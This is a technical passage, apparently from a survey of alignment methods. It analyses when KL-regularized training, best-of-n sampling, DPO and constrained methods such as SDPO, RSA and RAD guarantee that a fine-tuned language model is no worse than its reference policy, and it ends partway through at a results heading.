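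The fewer pairs of outcomes the order ranks, the more sets count as non-decreasing, and the fewer policies pass.

### If any response might be the bad one

At the extreme, the developer doesn't know how any response compares with another. Suppose one response is bad and it could be any of them. For π to be no worse whichever one it is, π must satisfy

π(y) ≤ π0(y) for every response y.

But each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so if π gave any response less probability than π0 does, it would have to give another response more. Therefore, only π0 itself passes.

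No KL limit above zero can guarantee that outcomes won't get worse, because without information about which responses are good, any change might be harmful. Two possible rankings are enough to rule out all change if one is the reverse of the other and neither has ties. For every m, outcome dominance under the first ranking requires the top m responses to be at least as likely in total as before. In the reverse ranking, the same m responses are at the bottom, so they must be at most as likely in total. Their total probability therefore stays the same for every m, and so does the probability of each response.

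Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a similar result for learning from an expert's behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a cost function under which the expert does better than other policies, and a learner then trains on that cost. If any function of states and actions can serve as the cost, and the method doesn't favor some functions over others, the learner's occupancy measure exactly matches the expert's.

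Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching is impractical because a limited set of demonstrations leaves out most states and actions, and the learner would have to avoid all of those. Some earlier methods consider only a restricted class of costs, such as weighted sums of chosen features, and look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert on every cost in that class. This makes learning easier and allows the policy to differ from the expert. But if the true cost isn't in the class, the policy may still do worse than the expert on it. Similarly, a policy that dominates the reference on a chosen V may do worse than the reference on the true objective if V differs from that objective.

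Even a little knowledge about outcomes allows the policy to differ from the reference. If the developer is sure that advising the user to ask a pharmacist can't be the bad response, the policy can give that advice more often and every other response less often. Any other change could be unsafe, depending on which response is bad. A developer who insists on this guarantee but knows little about outcomes will therefore get a more evasive model.

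The density-ratio cap makes a weaker promise that needs no ordering. If π(y) ≤ k·π0(y) for every response, then

P(V ≤ t under π) ≤ k·P(V ≤ t under π0)

for every threshold and every possible V. With k = 1 this is the ignorance result, and only the reference passes. With k = 2, a policy can already change substantially. As with quantilizers, the promise is worth most when the reference rarely causes serious harm.

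### Rankings that partly agree

People who rank a policy's outputs usually agree on some comparisons and disagree on others. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SDPO, that tries to improve the policy for every one of them. Under its expected-utility definition, a policy dominates the reference for a given ranking if its expected reward is at least as high as the reference's under every reward function consistent with that ranking. SDPO needs only the rankings and doesn't estimate anyone's reward function.

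To satisfy this definition, SDPO moves probability from one output to another only if every ranker ranks the second at least as high. Such a move can't lower the expected reward under any consistent reward function. For a set of sampled outputs, the algorithm goes through the rankers in random order and moves some probability to each ranker's top output from outputs that all the rankers place lower. It then trains the policy toward the resulting probabilities.

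This rule is sufficient for dominance, but it isn't necessary. Take four responses that two people rank as follows:

| Response | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker 1's favorite | 1st | 3rd | 25% | 35% |
| Compromise | 2nd | 2nd | 25% | 15% |
| Ranker 2's favorite | 3rd | 1st | 25% | 35% |
| Bad response | 4th | 4th | 25% | 15% |

For each person, the probability of their favorite response rises from 25% to 35%, the combined probability of their top two stays at 50%, and that of their top three rises from 75% to 85%. The change therefore satisfies the definition for both people. SDPO's rule doesn't allow it, because the compromise loses probability and there is no response that both people prefer to it.

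SDPO's stricter rule allows only moves on which all the rankers agree, and these lead to exactly those policies that are no worse than the reference for anyone who shares the rankers' common judgments. This follows from the version of Strassen's theorem for finite partially ordered sets in *Determinantal Processes and Stochastic Domination* (2020). In the table, a third person might also put the bad response last but like the compromise best. That person could lose from the change that both rankers welcome, but not from any change that SDPO's rule allows.

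Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO in Point Bot, a simulation in which a robot moves across a plane to a goal. Two rankers preferred shorter paths, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain gray regions. The reference policy had learned from demonstrations that reflected both preferences. The researchers compared SDPO with a reward-model baseline, trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, and a self-play baseline called SPO, which learned from the rankers' choices between pairs of paths.

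The table below gives reward gains in standard deviations of the reference's reward. For the pairing score, the researchers took 100 paths from each policy and counted how many they could pair one to one so that the ranker preferred the new policy's path in each pair. This tests the pairing condition directly, whereas the win rate compares randomly chosen paths.

| Method | Reward gain, rankers 1 and 2 | Pairing score, rankers 1 and 2 | Win rate, rankers 1 and 2 |
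|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.843 / −0.404 | 79.0% / 36.4% | 78.7% / 36.2% |
| SPO | 1.800 / −0.223 | 100% / 41.0% | 96.6% / 40.8% |
| SDPO | 0.620 / 0.438 | 100% / 98.8% | 69.2% / 72.1% |

Only SDPO improved the average reward for both rankers, and it came close to full dominance for each. Its paths covered both ways of treating the gray regions and a range of compromises, while the reward-model policy produced only one kind of path. Protecting both rankers reduced the gain on an equal mixture of the two rewards, where SDPO gained 1.090 standard deviations and SPO gained 1.772.

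The reward-model baseline gained only 0.549 on that mixture, even though it trained on the true rewards. Its weights or training may have been poorly chosen, so this result is weak evidence against reward models in general. The experiment used two rankers and one simple simulation, so it doesn't show how well SDPO would work for a language model with thousands of users. If their rankings differ in enough ways, they will all agree on very few moves. SDPO extends the imitation method in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to dominate human demonstrations across a range of reward functions.

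The results also show why a win rate is a poor substitute for a test of dominance. SDPO won only 69.2% of random comparisons for ranker 1, but its paths could all be paired favorably. A high win rate doesn't guarantee dominance either. In the supplement example, the quantilizer with k = 10 beats the reference in 89% of random comparisons and ties in most of the rest, but it tells the dangerous falsehood ten times as often.

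### The cost of checking dominance

A hundred samples are enough to find a large difference between two policies, but they will usually miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand runs. Suppose a bad event has probability p per run. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

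(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million runs, a developer therefore needs about three million runs without a single case. At one minute per run, grading them would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, it would produce 3,000 false alarms. If it missed half of the real cases, the developer would need twice as many runs. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

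Even a policy that is better than the reference can easily fail such a test. In the supplement example, the developer needs 2,995 answers with no falsehoods to show that the policy's falsehood rate is at most the reference's 0.1%. A policy with the same rate as the reference would pass only 5% of the time. One with half that rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time.

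A developer who doesn't know the reference's rate has to sample both policies. They would have to grade about 18,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of noticing that falsehoods had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Checking every threshold at once takes even more answers. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 graded outcomes determine the whole curve F(t) to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, and narrowing this to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million. If the two policies are equally likely to produce some bad outcome, no finite sample can prove that the new one isn't very slightly worse.

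KL divergence is much easier to estimate because it requires only the two models' probabilities. For the supplement policy at β = 1, 1,000 responses would give an estimate of about 0.18 ± 0.04 nats.

This estimate can also miss rare events. A response that π gives once in a million times and π0 once in a trillion adds only 0.000014 nats to the sum, even though it has become a million times as likely. If π0 never gives the response, the true divergence is infinite, but a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly not include the response. So a low estimate doesn't show that π has no new rare harms. Bounding a known harm still requires an estimate of how often π0 causes it.

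## When KL-regularized training produces dominance by itself

If training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the new policy dominates the reference on the proxy reward for every prompt and every β. Whether it also dominates on the outcome value depends on how that value is related to the proxy reward.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

For a single prompt, define a policy π* by

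π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π0[exp(U/β)].

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This requires Z to be finite, which a bounded reward ensures. Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z. If we substitute this for U in the objective of any policy π, the π0 terms cancel, leaving

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·ln Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π‖π*) is zero only when π = π*, so the exponential tilt π* is the only optimum. Dymetman derives it the same way, without calculus, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a formula from physics and control theory.

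In the supplement example at β = 1, Z = 0.200 + 1.900 + 0.739 + 0.055 = 2.894. The objective's maximum is therefore ln 2.894 = 1.063, compared with 0.903 for the reference.

The quantity β·ln Z is also a threshold, because π*(y)/π0(y) = exp((U(y) − β·ln Z)/β). A response becomes more likely if its proxy reward U(y) is above β·ln Z and less likely if it is below. The threshold is close to the reference's average U when β is very large, and it rises toward the highest U as β shrinks. In the example, it is 0.93 at β = 5 and 1.06 at β = 1, so ordinary answers, with U = 1, become slightly more common at β = 5 but rarer at β = 1.

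### Dominance on the proxy reward

The ratio π*/π0 depends on a response only through U, and it rises with U. Its average under the reference is 1, because π*'s probabilities sum to 1. For any threshold t, the responses with U ≤ t have smaller ratios than the rest, so their average ratio can't exceed 1. It follows that

P(U ≤ t under π*) = P(U ≤ t under π0) · (average ratio among responses with U ≤ t) ≤ P(U ≤ t under π0).

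This is outcome dominance with U in place of V. Since it holds for each prompt, it also holds for any fixed mix of prompts.

The proof applies whenever the ratio of one policy's probabilities to another's never falls as U rises. It therefore covers the quantilizer, whose ratio to the reference policy is 0 below a cutoff and k above it. It also shows that, of two KL-regularized policies with the same reference policy, the one with the smaller β dominates the other on U.

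In the supplement example at β = 1, the probability that U is at or below 0 falls from 0.200 to 0.069, at or below 1 from 0.899 to 0.726, and at or below 2 from 0.999 to 0.981. The last improvement comes entirely from falsehoods, which have the top score of 4.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes a model's output without training it. The developer draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest U. The winner scores at or below t only if all n responses do, so

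P(U ≤ t under best-of-n) = P(U ≤ t under π0)ⁿ ≤ P(U ≤ t under π0).

Mroueh states this result as dominance at every quantile. He also proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. When no two responses tie, a response better than a fraction u of the reference's responses becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives exactly that bound. Ties make the divergence smaller, as in the supplement example:

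| Policy | KL (nats) | P(U ≤ 0) | P(U ≤ 1) | P(U ≤ 2) | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.200 | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.889 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.069 | 0.726 | 0.981 | 1.243 | 0.979 |
| Best of 2 | 0.13 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.998 | 1.156 | 1.128 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.014 | 0.389 | 0.784 | 2.029 | −0.99 |
| Best of 16 | 1.47 | under 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.984 | 1.850 | 1.627 |

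All four policies dominate the reference on U, but at about 1.45 nats, best-of-16 is by far the better assistant. It uses only the order of the scores, so the falsehood's score of 4 has no more effect than a score of 2.1 would. It also caps the density ratio, since choosing from n draws can make no response more than n times as likely. The falsehood becomes 16 times as common under best-of-16, a far smaller increase than under the tilt at β = 0.5, but neither policy dominates the reference on V.

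### When dominance carries over to the outcome value

The tilt multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score U by the same factor, so it changes how often each score occurs but not how good the responses with that score are. Best-of-n also has this property if it breaks ties at random, and Mroueh explicitly assumes it.

Let G(t|u) be the probability under the reference that V ≤ t, given that U = u. Since this conditional probability stays the same after tilting,

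P(V ≤ t under π*) = E_π*[G(t|U)], and P(V ≤ t under π0) = E_π0[G(t|U)].

Suppose that, on V, responses with a higher U always dominate those with a lower U. Then G(t|u) never rises as u rises, so −G(t|U) is a nondecreasing utility function of U. Its average is at least as high under π* as under π0, because π* dominates on U. Therefore P(V ≤ t) is no higher under π* than under π0 for any t, and π* also dominates on V.

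This condition tolerates a lot of error. The reward model can get every value wrong as long as it ranks them correctly. It can also be noisy. If U is V plus an independent, normally distributed error, higher values of V still become more likely as U rises, whatever the distribution of V.

The supplement example satisfies the condition from U = 0 to U = 2 but violates it at U = 4, where V is −10. If the reward model instead scored the falsehood 0, the same as an unhelpful answer, the score would still be 10 points too high, but V would tend to rise with U over the whole range. At β = 1, falsehoods would fall from 0.1% to 0.035% of answers, and the policy would dominate the reference on V.

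The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the falsehood scored 1, like an ordinary answer, the condition would fail, but falsehoods would still become slightly rarer at β = 1, where the break-even score would be 1.04. At β = 5 they would become slightly more common. Dominance on V at every β requires at least that the highest-scoring responses, taken as a group, dominate the reference, because the tilt concentrates on that group as β shrinks.

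### The weaker condition for the mean

Let s = 1/β, so that s = 0 gives the reference and a larger s gives a stronger tilt. The average outcome value under the tilt is E_π0[V·exp(sU)] / E_π0[exp(sU)]. Differentiating this ratio gives

d/ds E_s[V] = E_s[UV] − E_s[U]·E_s[V] = Cov_s(U, V),

where the subscript s means an average under the tilted policy. A slight tilt therefore raises the average V whenever U and V have a positive covariance under the reference. This is the same requirement that Laidlaw and colleagues place on a reasonable proxy. In the supplement example the covariance is 1.059 − 0.903·0.889 = 0.256, so the average rises at first. At β = 1 the covariance under the tilted policy is −0.29, so any further tilting lowers the average.

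Replacing V with an indicator of the event V ≤ t gives the slope of P(V ≤ t). At s = 0 it is

P(V ≤ t) · (average U among responses with V ≤ t − average U overall).

For a slight tilt to give dominance, responses with V at or below each threshold must not score higher on average than responses in general. The falsehood fails this test because it scores 4, against an average of 0.903. At β = 100, the average V is only 0.0026 higher than under the reference, but falsehoods are already 3.1% more common, so even a slight tilt breaks dominance.

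The covariance is the sum of each slope times the width of the range of thresholds t where it applies, with the sign reversed. In the example, the range from 0 to 1 contributes 0.1775, the range from 1 to 2 contributes 0.1097, and the range from −10 to 0 contributes −0.0310, for a total of 0.2562. The covariance can therefore be positive even with losses at some thresholds, if the gains at others outweigh them.

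When outcomes are pass or fail, only one threshold matters, so improving the mean is equivalent to dominance. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the covariance formula and test it on mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. Their proxy reward is the model's own log-probability for a response, so the tilt raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. They use a power of 4 (β = 1/3) and sample approximately from the tilted policy.

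This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, from 50.8% to 71.4%. In a network with random weights, where likelihood is unrelated to correctness, accuracy stayed at zero even though the average log-probability rose. In tests that replaced accuracy with artificial rewards correlated to different degrees with the log-probability, the gain grew roughly linearly with the covariance between reward and log-probability.

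The gain on MATH500 is dominance on the problem set as a whole, but not necessarily on each problem. If a model's most likely solution to some problem is wrong, a strong enough tilt will make it fail that problem more often.

### Why a trained model may lack even dominance on the proxy

A trained network only approximates the tilt. If its objective is δ below the maximum, its KL divergence from the tilt is exactly δ/β nats, by the identity used to derive the tilt. The probability it assigns to any event then differs from the tilt's by at most √(δ/(2β)), by Pinsker's inequality.

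Suppose that training in the supplement example at β = 1 stops 0.01 short of the maximum of 1.063, after achieving 94% of the possible improvement over the reference. The allowance is then 0.071. The tilt lowers P(U ≤ 0) by 0.131 and P(U ≤ 1) by 0.173. Both reductions exceed the allowance, so the trained policy must keep part of each. The tilt lowers P(U ≤ 2) by only 0.018, which is less than the allowance, so the trained policy may not keep any of that reduction.

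Training is even less certain to make rare bad responses rarer. If the tilt gives a low-scoring response a probability of 0.01%, a policy that produces it twice as often can be as little as 0.00004·β below the maximum of the regularized objective. Training is unlikely to correct such a small error.

Stopping early can also change the pattern of improvement. Suppose the supplement model has one adjustable number for each type of response, and each type's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. The first small step of gradient ascent changes each number in proportion to π0(y)·(U(y) − 0.903). The falsehood is so rare that its number hardly moves, while the numbers for ordinary and excellent answers rise much more. With a step size of 0.1, excellent answers become 0.9% more common, ordinary answers 0.5% more common, unhelpful answers 2.0% rarer and falsehoods 0.2% rarer.

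This policy dominates on V, because the chance of reaching each threshold has improved, but not on U, because the top score has become less likely. If training continues toward the tilt, falsehoods eventually become much more common, so a test early in training could be misleading. Parameters in a real network affect many responses at once, so its early path may be quite different.

Shared parameters also link the policy's behavior across prompts. Suppose that confident answers score higher than cautious ones on nine prompts out of ten and much lower on the tenth. A network that doesn't yet distinguish the prompts may become more confident on all of them, because this raises the average objective. The reference then dominates the new policy on U for the tenth prompt. If confident answers to that prompt have the lowest scores of all, the new policy also fails to dominate the reference over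 the whole mix of prompts.

### Preference methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Under the exponential tilt,

U(a) − U(b) = β·[ ln(π(a)/π0(a)) − ln(π(b)/π0(b)) ],

because Z cancels. DPO uses the right side to predict the labels and adjusts π until the predictions fit. With enough labels on enough pairs, and a network flexible enough to fit them, this gives the tilt itself, and with it dominance on U.

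With fewer pairs, a policy can change a lot without changing the DPO loss. Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the labels compare only A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because A is twice as likely as B in both. If C has the lowest proxy reward, the second policy is far worse than the reference.

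Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem elsewhere. They claim that DPO and KL-regularized training have equivalent objectives if and only if the tilt gives the preferred response the higher probability in every training pair. For a pair in which people prefer a, this requires

ln(π0(a)/π0(b)) > −(U(a) − U(b))/β.

In the supplement example, excellent and ordinary answers violate this condition at β = 1, because the left side is −1.94 and the right side is −1. The tilt gives excellent answers a probability of 25.5% and ordinary ones 65.7%, although people prefer the excellent ones. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO in such cases improves a response's standing relative to the reference but does not ensure that the better response becomes the more likely one.

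To prove the "only if" part, they start from the tilt and shift some probability within a pair from the rejected response to the preferred one. This lowers the DPO loss, so the tilt can't be DPO's optimum. But the argument works equally well when their condition holds. It depends on every label for the pair going the same way. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, some go the other way, and the expected loss for a pair is

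−σ(d)·ln σ(z) − σ(−d)·ln σ(−z),

where d = U(a) − U(b) and z is DPO's estimate of that difference. The minimum is at z = d, which is the tilt, regardless of which response is likelier. For the excellent and ordinary answers, 73% of the labels would favor the excellent one, and DPO would settle at the tilt's odds.

One-sided labels are still a problem because developers often have only one label per pair. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy pushes the two responses further apart, so it has no optimum at any finite distance. If the only label is one of the 27% that favor the ordinary answer, DPO also moves the pair in the wrong direction. In both cases, π/π0 may no longer depend on U as it does under the tilt, and dominance is then no longer guaranteed.

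Yang and colleagues found that their condition fails for 45.5% of response pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at β = 0.1. The difference between the two responses' log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.20. Gaps that large are expected for whole responses, because length and wording strongly affect their probability. The 45.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often the model gives good answers, and dominance on U doesn't require one phrasing to be more likely than another.

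Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), the proposed remedy, adds a reward for making the preferred response in each pair more likely than the rejected one. It implements this by subtracting a margin of γ·(1/π0(a) + 1/π0(b)) from DPO's estimate z, so the policy has to separate the pair further to reach the same loss. With γ large enough, the optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely in every training pair. If the formula is applied as written, the margin is enormous for long responses. If π0 gives a response a probability of exp(−35), 1/π0 is about 10¹⁵, and a margin of that size would leave almost no pull toward the reference.

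On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of replies to user requests, CPO won 26.6% of length-adjusted comparisons and DPO won 25.1%. When the researchers first made the reference worse by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, CPO won 27.6% and DPO won 17.2%. A weaker tie to the reference helps when the reference is bad, though these average win rates don't show whether either policy dominates the reference. The researchers also derive a version with hard constraints but haven't tested it.

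CPO's guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may amplify biases in them. In the supplement example, raters prefer the falsehood to an excellent answer. If a training pair contained these two replies, CPO with a large enough γ would make the falsehood more likely than the excellent answer.

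## Training under a KL penalty and a dominance constraint together

A developer who can measure outcome value separately from the proxy reward can add dominance as a constraint and keep the KL penalty in the objective, instead of relying on KL-regularized training alone to produce dominance.

### The joint problem

The problem is to

maximize E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0)

subject to P(V ≤ t under π) ≤ P(V ≤ t under π0) for every threshold t.

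The reference meets every constraint with equality, so there is always at least one policy to choose. The constraints are also linear, because P(V ≤ t under π) is just the sum of π(y) over the responses with V(y) ≤ t. If two policies dominate the reference, a policy that picks one of them at random for each answer does too. Together with the KL penalty, this means that the problem has a single best solution. (Portfolio choice is harder, because mixing two investments doesn't simply mix their outcome distributions.)

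To find the solution when V takes finitely many values, give each threshold a multiplier λ_t ≥ 0 and subtract

λ_t·( P(V ≤ t under π) − P(V ≤ t under π0) )

from the objective. A response with value v counts toward P(V ≤ t) at every threshold from v upward, so it incurs a charge equal to the sum of those multipliers. A worse response counts at more thresholds and incurs at least as large a charge. If u(v) is minus this charge, u never falls as v rises, and the objective becomes

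E_π[U + u(V)] − β·KL(π‖π0) − E_π0[u(V)].

The last term doesn't depend on π. What remains is ordinary KL-regularized training with the reward U + u(V), so the solution is the exponential tilt

π(y) = π0(y)·exp( (U(y) + u(V(y)))/β ) / Z.

The function u rises only at thresholds where the constraint binds. If the plain tilt already dominates the reference, u is zero and the plain tilt remains the solution.

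Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved that the multipliers of first-order dominance constraints are piecewise constant, nondecreasing utility functions. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) interprets this as requiring the solution to be preferable to the reference even under the least favorable utility function in the set. For tasks with many steps, *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) derives a dual problem that adds a learned utility of the constrained quantity to the reward for each state and action. It uses second-order dominance, so its utility functions are concave.

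### The supplement example under both requirements

In the supplement example, only the constraint on the falsehood binds. The solution keeps the falsehood at 0.1% and tilts the other three types by U as before. The fine in this table is the amount that u subtracts from the falsehood's score, in units of reward:

| β | KL (nats) | Unhelpful | Ordinary | Excellent | Falsehood | Average V | Average V, KL penalty alone | Fine |
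|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 12.3% | 70.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 1.033 | 0.994 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 7.0% | 66.9% | 26.0% | 0.1% | 1.179 | 0.979 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 0.1% | 1.474 | −0.99 | 2.81 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.988 | −10.0 | 2.23 |

At β = 1, the fine of 2.96 lowers the falsehood's score from 4 to 1.04, the level at which a response is neither more nor less likely than under the reference. With the constraint, the regularized objective reaches 1.047, compared with 1.063 without it and 0.903 for the reference, so about 90% of the possible gain remains. Dominance requires only that the policy match the reference's safety record, but a developer could set a much larger fine and remove the falsehood almost completely, which would lower the objective only to 1.043.

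A small β looks harmless in the table only because V is exact. Responses that both the reward model and the grader score too high can still become more common, and the KL penalty limits that increase much less tightly at β = 0.1 than at β = 1.

The constraint also fails to limit falsehoods unless the grader scores them below every other type of answer. If the grader scores them 2, like excellent answers, the plain tilt at β = 1 meets every constraint, the fine is zero, and falsehoods rise to 1.9%, just as they would without the constraint. The same happens if the grader recognizes falsehoods as bad but scores them 0, like unhelpful answers. Falsehoods and unhelpful answers together fall from 20.1% of answers to 8.8%, so the constraint is met even though falsehoods rise nineteenfold.

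### Requiring a better average

Researchers began by constraining the average cost across responses. Safe RLHF (2023) trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harm. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, the method then maximizes the KL-regularized reward while keeping the average cost below a fixed threshold. Limiting the cost of every possible response would be stricter, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, which is why many methods constrain only the average.

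In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead required the new policy's average safety score to exceed the reference's by a chosen margin. The solution is again an exponential tilt, with reward U + λV, where V is the safety score. The average constraint therefore allows only a linear u, whereas first-order dominance allows any nondecreasing function.

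In the supplement example with a margin of zero, the average constraint has no effect at β = 1, because the plain tilt already has a higher average V than the reference. At β = 0.5 the constraint binds, with λ = 0.067, and raises the average from −0.99 to the reference's 0.889. But 5.5% of answers are still falsehoods, 55 times the reference's rate, because a large increase in excellent answers offsets them in the average.

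Earlier methods found λ by repeatedly retraining the model, which was expensive and often unstable. Huang and colleagues showed that a developer can find it before training, using only scored samples from the reference. The same approach works for dominance. The developer looks for the nondecreasing function u that minimizes

β·ln E_π0[exp((U + u(V))/β)] − E_π0[u(V)],

and then trains once with the reward U + u(V). In the supplement example this gives the fine of 2.96. (For several prompts, the first term is an average of separate logarithms.) Huang and colleagues illustrated their method with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A sample that large would contain about 128 falsehoods at a rate of 0.1%, enough for a fair estimate of the fine.

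Comparing averages with the reference has another advantage. A cost model trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine whether one prompt's costs are higher than another's, because adding a constant to all the costs for one prompt doesn't change its predictions. Huang and colleagues point out that the constant doesn't affect their constraint, since it cancels when they subtract the reference's average.

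First-order dominance on the combined outcomes of many prompts doesn't have this property. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the new policy lowers the cost from 1 to 0 on the first and raises it from 0 to 1 on the second. Both policies have costs of 0 and 1 in equal shares, so the new policy passes. If we add 5 to every cost on the second prompt, the reference's costs become 1 and 5 and the new policy's become 0 and 6, so the new policy fails. A developer who uses such a cost model should either require dominance for each prompt separately or first put the prompts on a common scale, for example with labels that say whether each response is acceptable.

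### Paying more attention to the tail

Another group of methods replaces the average reward with a measure of the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RA-RLHF, a 2024 method that trains for CVaR. The paper's own method gives the model the desired level of caution as an input, so a developer can change that level without retraining. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer specify an improvement at any quantile of the reward. This is closer to dominance, which covers every quantile.

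*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to each token. Its method, RSA, uses nested risk measures, which are computed backward from the end of a response and give extra weight to bad continuations at every step. If a disaster requires two bad tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10%, it happens in 1% of responses. A nested measure that counts only the worst 10% at each step gives the response the same value as if the disaster were certain.

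RSA combines this measure with a KL penalty and a threshold on cost. It doesn't compare the cost distribution with the reference's, so it isn't a dominance method, and a policy could meet the threshold and still have more severe failures than the reference. The exact solution is a tilt that rewards helpfulness and subtracts a multiple of the cost. (The printed theorem loses the minus sign in its last step, and taken literally it would favor harmful tokens.)

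In the practical version, Zhang and colleagues first train for helpfulness, then train for safety with a fixed, deliberately large multiplier, and then average the weights of the two models. Fixing the multiplier avoids unstable updates to it, but averaging the models' weights doesn't average their output probabilities, so the theorem about the cost threshold no longer applies to the finished model.

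The RSA experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on R-Judge, a set of 569 multi-turn interactions, under attacks that inject instructions. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. SACPO is a similar method that uses ordinary averages.

| Method | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 39.7% |
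| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA, entropic risk | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |

The CVaR version improved on the original model in both respects. But these figures measure how well a model recognizes harm, not how often it causes rare harm. The test of RSA's own answers used 83 adversarial prompts. With one answer to each, a failure rate of 3.5% on such prompts would be plausible even if no answer failed, so the paper provides little evidence about rare harms.

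### How RAD trains against the reference's cost distribution

Chittepu and colleagues set out to enforce dominance itself. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. Let Q(q) and Q0(q) be the cost quantiles of the new policy and the reference, so that lower is better. Dominance requires Q(q) ≤ Q0(q) for every q. RAD instead solves

maximize E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0)

subject to ∫₀¹ max( Q0(q) − Q(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ.

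The integral adds up the favorable gaps, meaning the amounts by which the new policy's cost quantiles are below the reference's.

To estimate the integral, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy and from the reference, scores them with the cost model, and records the costs at N fixed quantile levels. These N costs are called quantile particles. The algorithm then treats the integral as an optimal-transport problem. A transport plan pairs probability in one cost distribution with probability in the other, and each pair has a value of max(reference cost − new cost, 0). The integral equals the smallest total value of any plan.

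For two sorted lists of equal length, pairing the costs in order already minimizes the total gap. Chittepu and colleagues add a small entropy term so that the total changes smoothly when any cost changes. They solve the resulting problem with Sinkhorn iterations, which repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of a table of pairings until each row and column has the required sum. The solution shows how much the total gap would grow if a particular quantile fell slightly.

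The last step turns these slopes into a bonus for each response. A response with cost c receives

λ · Σᵢ gᵢ·1(c ≤ qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the policy's cost at the i-th quantile level, gᵢ is the growth in the total gap per unit reduction in qᵢ, and 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Apart from the smoothing, gᵢ is 1/N where the new policy is already better than the reference and 0 where it is worse. The bonus never rises with cost, so it has the same form as the function u in the exact solution. The algorithm adds it to the KL-regularized reward and updates the policy with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, using two responses per prompt. It raises λ when the total gap is below κ and lowers it when the gap is above κ.

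Calculating the exact slope of a quantile requires dividing by the probability density at that point. The researchers don't know the density, so they omit this step, which matters for rare harms. If the new policy were better at every quantile, the exact bonus would fall in proportion to a response's cost, but the approximate bonus would depend only on the response's rank among the policy's own responses. The bonuses for a response at the 99th percentile of cost and one with a thousand times that cost would then differ by at most 1% of λ. This makes training less sensitive to large errors in the cost model, but also to the severity of the worst responses.

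Quantile weights partly make up for this. RAD can multiply each gap by a weight w(q), chosen to match a spectral risk measure. Equal weights correspond to the average cost. For CVaR over the worst 10%, the weight is 10 in the top tenth of costs and zero elsewhere, which raises the difference in the bonus from 1% of λ to 10%. Other weightings rise gradually toward the upper tail.

### Results with a small language model

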